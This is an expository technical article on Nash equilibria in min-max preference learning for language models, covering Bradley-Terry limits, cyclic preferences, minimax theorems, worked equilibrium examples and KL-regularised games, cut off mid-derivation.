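# Nash equilibria in min-max preference learning: when they exist and whether training finds them

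## Preference learning as a game between two players

In preference learning, people, or a model standing in for them, pick the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training shifts the model towards the kind of response that wins. Developers use it to turn a language model that continues text into an assistant that answers questions. Most methods treat the task as optimisation, fitting a score to the comparisons and then training the model to increase that score. Other methods treat it as a game in which the model trains against an opponent. The opponent may be another copy of the model, a learned reward, a classifier that separates generated text from human text, or an attacker that produces hostile prompts. These methods aim at a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Whether an equilibrium exists depends on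 how the game is defined, and even when one exists, training may not reach it.

### From comparisons to a reward

The standard pipeline is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) breaks it into three steps: train a language model that can follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against that reward model.

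An annotator reads a conversation, sees two candidate replies and marks which is better, often on a graded scale. A five-point scale runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", while an eight-point scale has no tie. Training usually discards the grades and keeps only the winner. Some comparisons need no annotator. In mathematics, for example, a correct answer can be treated as the winner and an incorrect one as the loser. According to Lambert, annotators favour long answers, certain formatting, flattering replies and replies that open well, and any game built on their choices inherits these biases.

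Write P(y ≻ y' | x) for the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers response y to response y' given prompt x. This is the preference function. The two orders sum to 1, so a response ties with itself at ½. (The prompt drops out of the notation below wherever it plays no part.)

The reward model rests on a much stronger assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every response a single score r(y) and sets

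P(y ≻ y') = exp r(y) / (exp r(y) + exp r(y')) = σ(r(y) − r(y')),

where σ is the logistic function. Three responses with scores 0, log 2 and log 9 show how it works. The third beats the first nine times in ten and the second nine times in eleven, and the second beats the first two times in three. Three numbers fix every pairing. In practice the reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, and training minimises −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over the collected pairs.

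The last step adjusts the policy, which gives a probability distribution over responses for each prompt. Reinforcement learning increases the policy's expected reward minus a KL penalty, which penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference policy.

### Where a single score fails

Suppose a third of the population ranks three responses in the order y₁, y₂, y₃, a third ranks them y₂, y₃, y₁, and the last third ranks them y₃, y₁, y₂. Each person's preferences are consistent, but two people in three prefer y₁ to y₂, two in three prefer y₂ to y₃, and two in three prefer y₃ to y₁. This cycle is known as Condorcet's paradox. A score r that agreed with all three majorities would need r(y₁) > r(y₂) > r(y₃) > r(y₁), which is impossible whether or not the score is used with the Bradley-Terry formula.

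Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, if no pair of responses ties exactly, a score that agrees with every majority exists if and only if the preferences contain no cycle. A score can agree with every majority without matching the preference probabilities, so preferences without cycles can still violate Bradley-Terry.

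When preferences form a cycle, Bradley-Terry scores can depend on how often each response appears in the data. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) shows that the best Bradley-Terry fit reproduces each response's average win rate against the policy that generated the data. In the three-way cycle, with all three responses equally common, every average is ½. The fit therefore gives them equal scores and predicts even odds for each pair, although the true odds are two to one. If y₁ instead makes up half of the data and the others a quarter each, with the same preferences, the averages become 50% for y₁, 46% for y₂ and 54% for y₃. The fit then gives y₃ the top score because it tends to beat y₁, the most common response.

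The same paper gives an example of how this affects the trained model. Three groups of people each have one strong preference and are otherwise indifferent, and their pooled preferences form a cycle. When the groups make up 30, 35 and 35 per cent of the population, the reward maximiser produces y₁ every time (ignoring the KL penalty). If the first group grows slightly past a third, the maximiser produces y₂ every time. The equilibrium of the corresponding game gives the three responses probabilities of 35, 35 and 30 per cent, which vary smoothly with the group sizes.

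It is unclear how common cycles are in real data. Liu and colleagues prove that if at least three annotators each draw a ranking at random, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. Their random model lets some responses be better than others, but only by a bounded factor. This assumption is doubtful for the set of all possible language model outputs, because most of them are gibberish that any annotator would rank last. For three responses, they find that about 6% of the possible ways to divide a population among the six rankings produce a cycle.

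Most public evidence on cyclic preferences comes from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous language models. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) compared 15,001 decisive votes over 74 pairs of models with 2,000 datasets simulated from a fitted Bradley-Terry model. The real votes contained more cyclic structure than sampling noise would produce, narrowly under one minimum number of votes per pair (p = 0.046) and more clearly under a stricter one (p = 0.008). However, the votes pool many prompts and voters, and pooling alone can create cycles. In another analysis of Arena data, *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) found that GPT-4 beat every other model selected, although the preferences did not form a total ordering. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) used 1.8 million votes and found that results between two versions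 of the same model are more lopsided than a Bradley-Terry fit predicts, by a factor of 1.37, but correcting for this barely changed the leaderboard. Language-model judges, which often replace human annotators, can also be non-transitive. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found non-transitive verdicts on individual prompts and traced many of them to the order in which the judge saw the two answers.

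Bradley-Terry is wrong in detail, but it still ranks models about right on Arena data. Those rankings compare whole models, averaged over prompts. A policy has to choose among responses to a single prompt, and the averages give little evidence of how often those responses form a cycle.

### The preference game

The game formulation drops the score and works with the preference function itself. Two players each pick a policy, π and π'. A prompt x arrives from a distribution ρ, each policy produces a response, and the first player's payoff is the probability of winning the comparison:

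P(π ≻ π') = E[P(y ≻ y' | x)], with x from ρ, y from π(· | x) and y' from π'(· | x).

The second player receives 1 − P(π ≻ π'), so the payoffs always add up to 1 and the game is constant-sum. Subtracting ½ from each payoff makes it zero-sum without changing either player's incentives, and papers use the two forms interchangeably.

A best reply to a policy is one that achieves the highest possible payoff against it. A Nash equilibrium is a pair (π\*, π'\*) in which each policy is a best reply to the other, so that for all π and π'

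P(π ≻ π'\*) ≤ P(π\* ≻ π'\*) ≤ P(π\* ≻ π').

Mathematicians call such a pair a saddle point. The payoff at a saddle point is the value of the game, which is ½ in the preference game because the players have the same options and their roles are interchangeable. An equilibrium policy therefore wins at least half the time, on average over prompts, against any opponent.

A best reply to one fixed opponent may lose to a stronger opponent. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about IPO (identity preference optimisation), which maximises the win rate against a fixed distribution of responses. IPO optimises pairwise preferences directly and needs no reward model, but its opponent never adapts.

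The max-min is the best payoff the first player can guarantee when the second player sees its choice and replies. The min-max is the lowest payoff the second player can hold the first to when the first player sees the second's choice and replies. The max-min never exceeds the min-max. An equilibrium requires the two to be equal and each player to have a strategy that attains the common value. Under mild further conditions, the two are equal when each strategy set is convex and the payoff is convex-concave, meaning convex in the minimising player's strategy and concave in the maximising player's. The payoff P(π ≻ π') is linear in each policy, so it is convex-concave.

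To say how far a policy falls short, take the best opponent's win rate against it and subtract one half:

exploitability(π) = max over π' of P(π' ≻ π) − ½.

This is zero exactly at equilibrium. In the three-way cycle, the policy that always answers y₁ loses two times in three to one that always answers y₃, so its exploitability is 1/6. Mixing y₁ and y₂ equally brings it down to 1/12, and mixing all three equally brings it to 0. The duality gap adds up what both players could gain by best replies. Cai and colleagues give it for a candidate π playing both sides as

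gap(π) = max over π₁ of J(π₁, π) − min over π₂ of J(π, π₂),

where J is the first player's payoff. In the preference game this equals twice the exploitability, so the policy that always answers y₁ has a gap of 1/3. Papers report one or the other, and a factor of two between two results may mean nothing more than that. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) defines one gap for the original game and another for the game with KL penalties, and a small value of the second does not by itself make the first small.

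### Four ways to choose the opponent

The opponent need not be another policy. Cai and colleagues describe methods that train a policy and a reward model adversarially, so that the reward model adapts as the policy's outputs change, and others in which an attacker searches for prompts that break a defender. The players in these games have different strategy sets, so the game is no longer symmetric and its value is no longer guaranteed to be ½. The table gives a typical payoff for each formulation, though individual papers vary them.

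| Players | Strategies | Payoff to the first player | Zero-sum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy against policy | Both: a distribution over responses for each prompt | Probability that its response wins | Yes, after subtracting ½ |
| Policy against learned reward | Policy: as above. Reward model: a score for every response, from an allowed set | Mean score of its responses minus mean score of comparison responses | Yes, if the reward model lowers this same quantity. No, if it fits fresh preference labels on the policy's responses |
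| Generator against discriminator | Generator: a distribution over responses. Discriminator: a rating of how human a text looks | The discriminator's classification loss | Yes, if both train on this loss. No, if the generator trains on a different one |
| Defender against attacker | Defender: a distribution over responses. Attacker: a distribution over prompts | Mean safety score of its responses | Yes, if the attacker receives exactly the negative. No, if the defender also earns credit for helpfulness on the attacker's prompts |

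A payoff term that depends on only one player's strategy can be added without making the game lose its zero-sum property, provided the opposite amount is added to the other player's payoff. This changes no best reply, because the other player has no influence over the term. Munos and colleagues treat the KL penalty this way, counting each policy's penalty as a gain for its opponent, so the game stays constant-sum. A bonus for variety in the attacker's prompts can be handled the same way, but a term for helpfulness on those prompts cannot, because both players affect it.

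### Responses, distributions, weights

One can pose any of these games at three levels, and a theorem for one level need not hold at the next.

At the lowest level, each player commits to a single response. In the three-way cycle, the max-min is then 1/3, because every response the first player can pick has another that beats it two times in three, and the min-max is 2/3. Because these values differ, there is no equilibrium. Liu and colleagues show that, without ties, an equilibrium in single responses exists if and only if one response beats every other by a majority. The other responses can still form a cycle. In one of their examples, three responses beat each other in a circle while a fourth beats them 53, 52 and 51 per cent of the time, and the unique equilibrium is for both players always to give the fourth.

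At the middle level, the game in probability space, each player picks a distribution over responses. In the three-way cycle, max-min and min-max are now both ½, and the even mixture attains both. For finitely many responses, von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees an equilibrium for any preference function. Restricting the distributions can still change the solution, and it can make maximising reward and maximising win rate disagree even when Bradley-Terry holds exactly. Munos and colleagues give an example with three responses scored 0, log 2 and log 9, where the policy must give the worst response exactly twice the probability of the best. Mixing the worst and best responses then gives the highest expected reward, but always giving the middle response beats that mixture with probability 50/99.

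That restricted set is at least convex: averaging two permitted policies gives another permitted policy, so an equilibrium survives. At the third level, in weight space, the strategies are the parameters of a network, and averaging two sets of weights does not average the distributions they produce. The payoff can lose its shape as well. Take one prompt and two responses, of which people prefer the first 70% of the time, and a "network" with a single weight θ that gives the first response with probability σ(θ). Against an opponent with weight φ the payoff is

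½ + 0.2 (σ(θ) − σ(φ)).

In probability space, the equilibrium is always to give the first response, but in weight space there is no equilibrium, because a larger θ always does a little better and no finite θ reaches probability 1. The payoff is also convex in θ below zero, where a maximising player would need it to be concave. A KL penalty would restore an equilibrium in this small case, but the payoff would still not be concave where it needs to be. Munos and colleagues' convergence theorem covers tabular policies, which store a separate probability for every response. For networks, they offer an algorithm inspired by the theorem and report experiments with it.

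### Gradients and monotone games

Networks train by gradients, and the simplest gradient method for a game is gradient descent-ascent. Let x minimise and z maximise a payoff f(x, z). With step size η, each round sets

x ← x − η ∇ₓf(x, z) and z ← z + η ∇_z f(x, z).

The players can update x and z simultaneously, both using the old values, or in turn, using the new x to update z. If x and z are probability distributions, each step also needs a correction to keep the probabilities non-negative and summing to 1.

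Convexity and concavity describe each player's payoff separately, whereas a convergence proof has to control both updates at once. Most such proofs rest on a condition on the combined gradient field. Stack the two strategies into one vector w, and stack each player's gradient of its own payoff into v(w). The game is monotone if, for every pair w₁ and w₂,

(v(w₁) − v(w₂)) · (w₁ − w₂) ≤ 0.

Papers that define the field with losses instead of payoffs use ≥ in place of ≤. Every convex-concave zero-sum game satisfies the condition. For the preference game in probability space, Munos and colleagues show that the preference terms on the left-hand side cancel, leaving −τ times a sum of KL divergences between the policies compared, where τ is the strength of the penalty. The inequality is therefore strict when τ > 0 and the two pairs of policies differ. If τ = 0, the left-hand side is zero everywhere,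 so the game is monotone but not strictly monotone, and simple gradient methods can circle the equilibrium without converging. The one-weight network above violates the condition because its payoff gradient increases with θ between θ = −2 and θ = −1, which makes the product positive.

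## Check that the game between two policies has an equilibrium

A preference game over finitely many responses has an equilibrium, even if preferences are cyclic, as long as the players can mix responses freely. An equilibrium may not exist if players cannot mix, if responses can grow without limit, or if a tiny change in a response can flip the judge's verdict.

### Three minimax theorems

John von Neumann proved the first minimax theorem in 1928. According to *On General Minimax Theorems* (Sion, 1958), Jean Ville and Abraham Wald extended it to infinite-dimensional strategy sets with payoffs that were still linear, and Max Shiffman seems to have been the first to consider concave-convex payoffs. Sion weakened the conditions on the payoff further. *A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem* (Glicksberg, 1952) had already covered games with a continuum of choices by generalizing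 Kakutani's theorem.

| Theorem | Strategy sets | Payoff | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann | All distributions over a finite list (a simplex), for each player | Bilinear: linear in each player's distribution when the other's is fixed | A saddle point exists |
| Sion | Both convex, at least one compact | Quasi-concave and upper semicontinuous for the maximiser, quasi-convex and lower semicontinuous for the minimiser | Max-min equals min-max. If both sets are compact, a saddle point exists |
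| Glicksberg | Both compact, and players may randomise | Continuous in the two choices together | A saddle point exists in randomised strategies |

Roughly, a set of strategies is compact if every sequence in it has a subsequence that converges to a member of the set. A payoff is quasi-concave if, for every level c, the strategies that earn at least c form a convex set. It is upper semicontinuous if, whenever a sequence of strategies and their payoffs both converge, the maximiser's payoff at the limiting strategy is at least the limit of the payoffs. The minimiser's conditions, quasi-convexity and lower semicontinuity, replace "at least" with "at most" in these two definitions.

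The ordinary preference game needs only von Neumann's theorem. A language model builds a response from a fixed vocabulary of tokens, which are words or parts of words. With 100,000 tokens and a limit of 1,000 tokens per response there are about 10^5000 possible responses, far too many to list but still finitely many. For one prompt the payoff is

P(π ≻ π') = Σ_y Σ_y' π(y) π'(y') P(y ≻ y'),

which is bilinear. The theorem places no condition on the individual numbers P(y ≻ y'), so cycles do no harm. With many prompts, the players can solve each prompt separately, because the total payoff is an average over prompts and a free choice at one prompt does not limit the choice at another.

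Sion's theorem is useful when the payoff is not linear in each player's policy or when only some policies are permitted. A KL penalty makes the payoff concave in a player's own policy and convex in the opponent's. Munos and colleagues use the theorem to show that the game with this penalty has an equilibrium, and they prove separately that it has only one. The theorem also covers any closed convex set of policies, such as all those within a given KL divergence of the reference policy.

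Quasi-concavity is a weaker condition than concavity. In the one-weight network described earlier, the payoff ½ + 0.2 (σ(θ) − σ(φ)) is not concave in θ, but it always rises with θ, so it is quasi-concave. If both weights must lie between −5 and 5, the theorem guarantees an equilibrium, which has both weights at 5. With many weights, the payoff is generally not even quasi-concave.

Glicksberg's theorem covers responses that vary continuously, such as the length of an audio clip or the path of a robot arm. The idea of the proof is to map each pair of strategies to the set of all pairs of best replies to it. Two best replies to the same opponent earn the same payoff, and so does any mixture of them, so this set is convex. Kakutani's fixed point theorem then gives a pair that belongs to its own set. Each strategy in that pair is a best reply to the other, so the pair is an equilibrium. Kakutani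 had proved his theorem for finite-dimensional spaces, and Glicksberg extended it to the infinite-dimensional spaces needed for distributions over a continuum.

### Antisymmetry sets the value at one half

The preference function satisfies P(π ≻ π') = 1 − P(π' ≻ π), a property called antisymmetry. Let v be the max-min. Then

min over π' of max over π of P(π ≻ π')
= min over π' of max over π of [1 − P(π' ≻ π)]
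= 1 − max over π' of min over π of P(π' ≻ π)
= 1 − v.

So the min-max is always one minus the max-min. Where a minimax theorem applies, the two are equal, and v = ½.

Let π\* be a policy that attains the max-min. Then P(π\* ≻ π') ≥ ½ for every π', so P(π' ≻ π\*) ≤ ½ by antisymmetry. No policy can therefore do better than ½ against π\*, and π\* itself gets exactly ½, so the pair (π\*, π\*) is an equilibrium.

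The proof uses the minimax theorem only to rule out v < ½. Even without the theorem, the max-min cannot exceed ½, because the opponent can always copy the first player. Where no minimax theorem applies, the max-min can be below ½ and the min-max above it by the same amount, as with the values 1/3 and 2/3 when players in the three-way cycle had to commit to one response.

An opponent with extra options, such as longer answers or a search engine that the policy lacks, may lower the value below ½. KL penalties do not change the result if both players have the same penalty coefficient and reference policy, because the two penalties cancel when the policies are equal.

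An equilibrium may consist of two different policies, but each wins at least half the time against every opponent, so either one paired with itself is also an equilibrium. A developer therefore needs to train and keep only one policy. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) proves that with a KL penalty the two policies are always the same. It also lists two older names for an equilibrium policy, the minimax winner and the von Neumann winner.

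### A cycle of three responses, solved

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with P(A ≻ B) = 0.8, P(B ≻ C) = 0.7 and P(C ≻ A) = 0.6. The table gives the probability that the row response beats the column response.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

No policy that always gives the same response is an equilibrium. A policy that always answers A loses to C 60% of the time, so its exploitability is 0.1. Always answering B has exploitability 0.3, because A beats B 80% of the time. Always answering C has exploitability 0.2.

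An equilibrium policy must use all three responses. If it never used C, it would have to use only A, because A wins more than half the time against any mixture of A and B that includes some B. But C beats A, so always answering A is not an equilibrium. The same argument works for the other two responses. No response can win more than half the time against an equilibrium policy, and the average of the three win rates, weighted by the policy's own probabilities, must be exactly half because a policy ties with itself. Since all three probabilities are positive, each response wins exactly half the time.

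Let a, b and c be the probabilities of the three responses. A beats B by a margin of 0.3 over an even chance and falls short against C by 0.1, so A breaks even when 0.3b = 0.1c. B breaks even when 0.2c = 0.3a, and C when 0.1a = 0.2b. These equations give a = 2b and c = 3b, and since the probabilities sum to 1,

a = 1/3, b = 1/6, c = 1/2.

The win rates against this mixture are

A: 0.5 × 1/3 + 0.8 × 1/6 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.5
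B: 0.2 × 1/3 + 0.5 × 1/6 + 0.7 × 1/2 = 0.5
C: 0.6 × 1/3 + 0.3 × 1/6 + 0.5 × 1/2 = 0.5.

In any cycle of three, each response gets a probability proportional to the margin between the other two. Here C gets the largest share because A beats B by the widest margin. Only C beats A, so the policy must give C often enough to stop an opponent from profiting by answering A. The same rule gives the 35, 35 and 30 per cent in Munos and colleagues' example of three groups.

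The uniform policy, which gives each response with probability 1/3, is close to equilibrium but not an equilibrium. Against it, A wins (0.5 + 0.8 + 0.4)/3 = 56.7% of the time and B and C each win 46.7%, so its exploitability is 0.067. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to equally common responses would score A highest because A has the highest average win rate. A policy that maximised this score without a KL penalty would always answer A, and its exploitability would be 0.1, higher than the uniform policy's.

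Every response wins exactly half the time against the equilibrium policy, and so does every mixture of responses. The equilibrium policy therefore wins only 50% of comparisons against an opponent that always answers B, while a policy that always answers A would win 80%. This makes a high win rate against a weak baseline poor evidence that a policy is near equilibrium.

### When players cannot mix

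If both players must commit to a single response, the max-min in this example is 0.4 (the first player secures it by choosing A) and the min-max is 0.6. Because these values differ, there is no equilibrium, and a player that keeps switching to the best reply follows the cycle forever.

The same can happen when the players choose among a few saved versions of a model, known as checkpoints, even though each checkpoint already randomises over responses. Munos and colleagues give an example based on non-transitive dice. The responses are the numbers 1 to 9, and the larger number always wins. One policy picks evenly from 2, 4 and 9, a second from 1, 6 and 8, and a third from 3, 5 and 7. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each five times in nine. The three policies therefore form a cycle, even though the responses can be ranked from worst to best.

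Letting each player draw a checkpoint at random for each response restores the equilibrium, because the win rates between checkpoints define a finite game to which von Neumann's theorem applies. In the dice example, the equilibrium uses each checkpoint a third of the time. But it holds only against opponents built from the same three checkpoints. The mixture produces every number from 1 to 9 equally often, so an opponent that always answers 9 wins 17 of 18 comparisons, counting a tie as half a win. This gives the mixture an exploitability of 0.44 in the full game. A claim that a set of checkpoints has reached equilibrium is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the set of opponents.

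Published comparisons contain weak cycles of this kind. Munos and colleagues trained 14 summarisation models and had a large language model judge every pair. The model trained by RLHF beat one trained by self-play in 51.1% of comparisons, the self-play model beat one that averaged the policies from earlier in training in 51.2%, and the averaged model beat the RLHF model in 51.0%. If only these three were available, no single one would be an equilibrium. But margins of about one percentage point may be sampling noise, and the cycle does not affect the equilibrium of the full table, which is to always choose the one model that won between 53% and 98% of comparisons against each of the others.

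### When responses have no length limit

When preferences form a cycle, the game may have no equilibrium if each player must choose a single response. With finitely many responses, letting the players randomize guarantees one. With unlimited responses, randomizing may not help. For example, there is no equilibrium if answers can be any length and the judge always prefers the longer one, treating equal lengths as a tie.

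Suppose the longer answer always wins and length is unlimited. If 99% of a policy's answers run to 800 tokens or fewer, an opponent that always writes 801 tokens wins at least 99% of comparisons. More generally, for any ε > 0 there is a length N that the policy exceeds with probability less than ε, so an opponent that always writes N + 1 tokens wins with probability at least 1 − ε. Every policy's worst-case win rate is therefore 0 (strictly, an infimum, since the opponent may only approach it). The max-min is 0, the min-max is 1, and every policy has the largest possible exploitability, ½.

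The payoff in this game is still bilinear, and the set of policies is still convex but not compact. The policies "always write one token", "always write two tokens" and so on never approach any policy, because the probability moves to ever greater lengths. *A noncompact minimax theorem* (Ha, 1981) generalises Sion's result by relaxing the compactness condition, but one cannot simply drop it, since the length game meets all of Sion's other conditions and has no equilibrium.

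A cap of L tokens makes the list of responses finite and restores the equilibrium, in which both players always write L tokens. Real systems have such a cap, so the existence of an equilibrium is rarely in doubt, but in this game the cap alone determines what the equilibrium is. Raising it from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens doubles the length of every answer at equilibrium. If the judge in a preference game favours length, as Lambert reports human annotators do, whoever sets up the game should check whether changing the cap changes the equilibrium.

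The lack of an equilibrium matters much less if the judge's preference for longer answers levels off. Suppose preferences follow a Bradley-Terry model in which an answer of n tokens scores −1/n. Each extra token still helps a little, so there is no best length and no equilibrium. Yet a policy that always writes n tokens has exploitability below σ(1/n) − ½, which is about 0.0025 at 100 tokens, so a long enough answer solves the game for practical purposes. The max-min and the min-max are both ½ here, although no policy attains them.

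Capping the length of responses may not guarantee an equilibrium when responses form a continuum. Suppose a judge always prefers the longer of two audio clips, except that a clip of exactly 60 seconds, the maximum, loses to every shorter one. The possible lengths form a compact set, but preferences jump at 60 seconds, which violates Glicksberg's continuity condition. Against any policy, an opponent can choose a length so close to 60 seconds that the policy almost never produces a clip between that length and 60. The opponent's clip then beats nearly everything the policy produces, including any 60-second clips, so the max-min is again 0 and the min-max 1. If clips come only in whole seconds, the game is finite and both players choose 59.

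### Conversations with several turns

*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) extends the preference game to conversations with several turns. Each policy holds a separate conversation with the user (in training, usually a simulated one), starting from the same prompt, and the judge compares the two finished conversations. Comparing single turns could mislead. When a chatbot lacks information, asking the user for details may be best, but a rater who sees only that turn cannot tell how the conversation would have gone on.

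A policy now gives a distribution over answers at every point a conversation can reach. The probability of a whole conversation is the product of the probabilities of the policy's choices and the user's replies, so the payoff is no longer linear in the turn-by-turn probabilities. It need not be concave, or even quasi-concave. Suppose a conversation has two turns, the policy can write each in English or French, and the judge always prefers a conversation that keeps to one language over one that switches. Any other comparison is a tie, which counts as half a win. Against an opponent that always switches, "always English" and "always French" both win every comparison. Averaging their probabilities turn by turn gives a policy that picks a language at random each turn. This policy switches in half its conversations and wins only 75% of comparisons, whereas it would win all of them if the payoff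 were quasi-concave. None of the theorems in the table applies directly to these probabilities.

Shani and colleagues solve this by averaging policies in another way. Let x be a point in the conversation, and let ρ₁(x) and ρ₂(x) be the probabilities that policies π₁ and π₂ reach it. To mix the policies with weights c and 1 − c, set

π_c(y | x) = [c ρ₁(x) π₁(y | x) + (1 − c) ρ₂(x) π₂(y | x)] / [c ρ₁(x) + (1 − c) ρ₂(x)].

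Each policy counts in proportion to how likely it was to have arrived at x. After an English first turn, only "always English" could have led there, so the mixture continues in English. (Where neither policy can arrive, any choice will do.)

We can show by induction that π_c reaches every point x with probability c ρ₁(x) + (1 − c) ρ₂(x). This is true at the start, which every policy reaches with probability 1. If it is true at one turn, the denominator in the formula cancels with the probability of reaching x, so it is also true at the next turn. The probability of each finished conversation under π_c is therefore the weighted average of its probabilities under π₁ and π₂. The preference payoff depends only on these probabilities, so the payoff to π_c against any opponent is the same weighted average of the payoffs to π₁ and π₂.

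A payoff is called concave-convexlike if, for any two of the maximiser's strategies, some third strategy does at least as well as their weighted average against every opponent, and the mirror condition holds for the minimiser. Sion also proved a minimax theorem for such payoffs, which Shani and colleagues apply. Antisymmetry then gives a value of ½ and an equilibrium in which both players use the same policy, as in the single-turn game. Their proof includes a KL penalty on whole conversations, which they show is the expected sum of the penalties at each turn. Because the KL divergence is convex, the penalty for a mixture of two policies is no larger than the weighted average of their penalties.

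The formula assumes that the policy can see the point x at which it must choose. If the start of a long conversation has dropped out of a model's context window, the model cannot respond differently depending on whether the conversation began in English or French, so the proof no longer applies to the game.

The same reasoning applies within a single response. Shani and colleagues note that each token can be treated as a turn in a conversation where the user adds nothing. A set of next-token probabilities can then represent any distribution over responses, including the equilibrium. But averaging two checkpoints' next-token probabilities at every step does not mix their responses, because the average can switch between checkpoints partway through a response, just as the turn-by-turn average switched languages. Playing a mixture of checkpoints requires drawing one before the first token and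 using it for the whole response.

### More than two policies

In *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) have each of n policies compete against the other n − 1 at once. They infer from the game's symmetry that all players use the same policy at equilibrium.

The antisymmetry proof does not work for three or more players, because one player's loss is no longer a single opponent's gain. When the number of possible responses is finite, Kakutani's theorem still shows that there is an equilibrium in which all n players use the same policy. If n − 1 players all use a policy π, the remaining player's best replies form a convex set, with or without a KL penalty. The theorem then implies that some policy is a best reply to n − 1 copies of itself.

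A symmetric game can also have equilibria in which the players' policies differ. Suppose three players each answer A or B, and the judge picks the odd one out, choosing at random if all three agree. It is an equilibrium for all three to choose A or B with equal probability. But it is also an equilibrium for two players to answer A and the third to answer B. The third player always wins, and neither of the others can gain by switching to B, because the player left on A would then be the odd one out. A weak KL penalty does not remove every such equilibrium. With τ = 0.1 and a reference policy that answers A or B equally often, one equilibrium has the three players answering A about 95%, 5% and 50% of the time. Because symmetric rules don't guarantee equal policies, a training method meant to produce one shared policy has to impose it, for example by having the model play against copies of itself.

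## Decide on a KL penalty and account for the shift it causes

A preference game can have several equilibria, and simple gradient methods can circle them without converging. A KL penalty makes the equilibrium unique and convergence much easier to achieve. But it also moves the equilibrium, and the new equilibrium policy may lose more than half its comparisons against some opponents.

### Why the penalised game has exactly one equilibrium

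Let μ be the reference policy and τ > 0 the strength of the penalty. The first player's payoff becomes

P_τ(π ≻ π') = P(π ≻ π') − τ KL(π‖μ) + τ KL(π'‖μ), where KL(π‖μ) = Σ_y π(y) log(π(y)/μ(y)).

With several prompts, KL stands for the average over prompts. A Nash equilibrium of this game is a regularised equilibrium.

With π' fixed, the preference term is linear in π and the last term is constant. The KL divergence in the middle term is the sum of π(y) log π(y), minus another linear term. The function t log t has a positive second derivative, 1/t, so the KL divergence is strictly convex and −τ KL(π‖μ) is strictly concave. Adding linear and constant terms preserves this, so the whole payoff is strictly concave in π. With π fixed instead, the KL term in π' has a positive sign, so the payoff is strictly convex in π'.

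A strictly concave payoff has only one maximum, since the average of two would score higher than either, so every policy has a single best reply. Suppose (π₁, π₁') and (π₂, π₂') are both equilibria. In a zero-sum game, π₁ guarantees the first player at least the value of the game and π₂' limits the first player to at most that value, so (π₁, π₂') is also an equilibrium. Then π₁ and π₂ are both best replies to π₂', so they are equal, and the same argument gives π₁' = π₂'. Swapping the players' roles in an equilibrium produces another equilibrium, and since there is only one, both players must use the same policy.

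Munos and colleagues prove uniqueness from strict monotonicity instead. At an equilibrium, neither player can improve to first order by changing strategy, so the players' gradients v at two equilibria w₁ and w₂ satisfy v(w₁) · (w₂ − w₁) ≤ 0 and v(w₂) · (w₁ − w₂) ≤ 0. Adding these gives (v(w₁) − v(w₂)) · (w₁ − w₂) ≥ 0, but strict monotonicity makes the left-hand side negative unless w₁ = w₂. This proof also works for games that are not zero-sum.

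If the penalty is convex but not strictly convex, the equilibrium may not be unique. *RSPO* (2025), which covers self-play with general penalties, derives uniqueness from convexity alone. But a penalty of zero is convex, and with that penalty every pair of policies is an equilibrium if all responses tie.

### Every response keeps some probability

The regularised equilibrium gives positive probability to exactly the responses that μ can produce. Suppose μ sometimes produces a response y and π never does. Moving a small probability ε to y changes the win rate by at most ε but lowers the penalty by roughly τε log(1/ε), which is larger once ε is small enough, so adding y with a small enough probability always improves π. Responses that μ never produces are excluded because they would make the penalty infinite.

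Shani and colleagues prove the same result for conversations with several turns, where the equilibrium reaches exactly the points in the conversation that the reference policy can reach. They show that their training sequence converges to every equilibrium at those points. Since a sequence cannot have two limits, the equilibrium is unique there.

A language model gives every token some probability, so the regularised equilibrium can produce any response, including harmful ones, unless the developer cuts off unlikely tokens when sampling.

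### The fixed-point equation

To find the best reply to π', maximise Σ_y π(y) P(y ≻ π') − τ Σ_y π(y) log(π(y)/μ(y)) subject to the probabilities summing to 1. With a Lagrange multiplier λ for that constraint, setting the derivative for each response to zero gives

P(y ≻ π') − τ log(π(y)/μ(y)) − τ + λ = 0.

Solving for π(y) shows that π(y) is proportional to μ(y) exp(P(y ≻ π')/τ). At the equilibrium π' = π, so

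π(y) ∝ μ(y) exp(P(y ≻ π)/τ).

Ordinary RLHF with a KL penalty has a solution of the same form, with a reward r(y) in place of the win rate. But in the game, π appears on both sides of the equation, so one has to solve for it. Ye and colleagues point out that this difference disappears when the payoff is the log-odds of winning and Bradley-Terry holds, because the payoff is then r(y) − r(y') and the game splits into two separate reward problems.

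*Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* identifies the solution as a quantal response equilibrium (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995), in which players choose better options more often, but not always, and each player's probabilities account for the other's mistakes. A larger τ means more mistakes. If the reference policy μ is uniform, this is the standard logit version. Any other μ tilts the choices towards the options it already favours.

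Dividing the equation for one response by the equation for another gives

π(y)/π(z) = μ(y)/μ(z) × exp([P(y ≻ π) − P(z ≻ π)]/τ).

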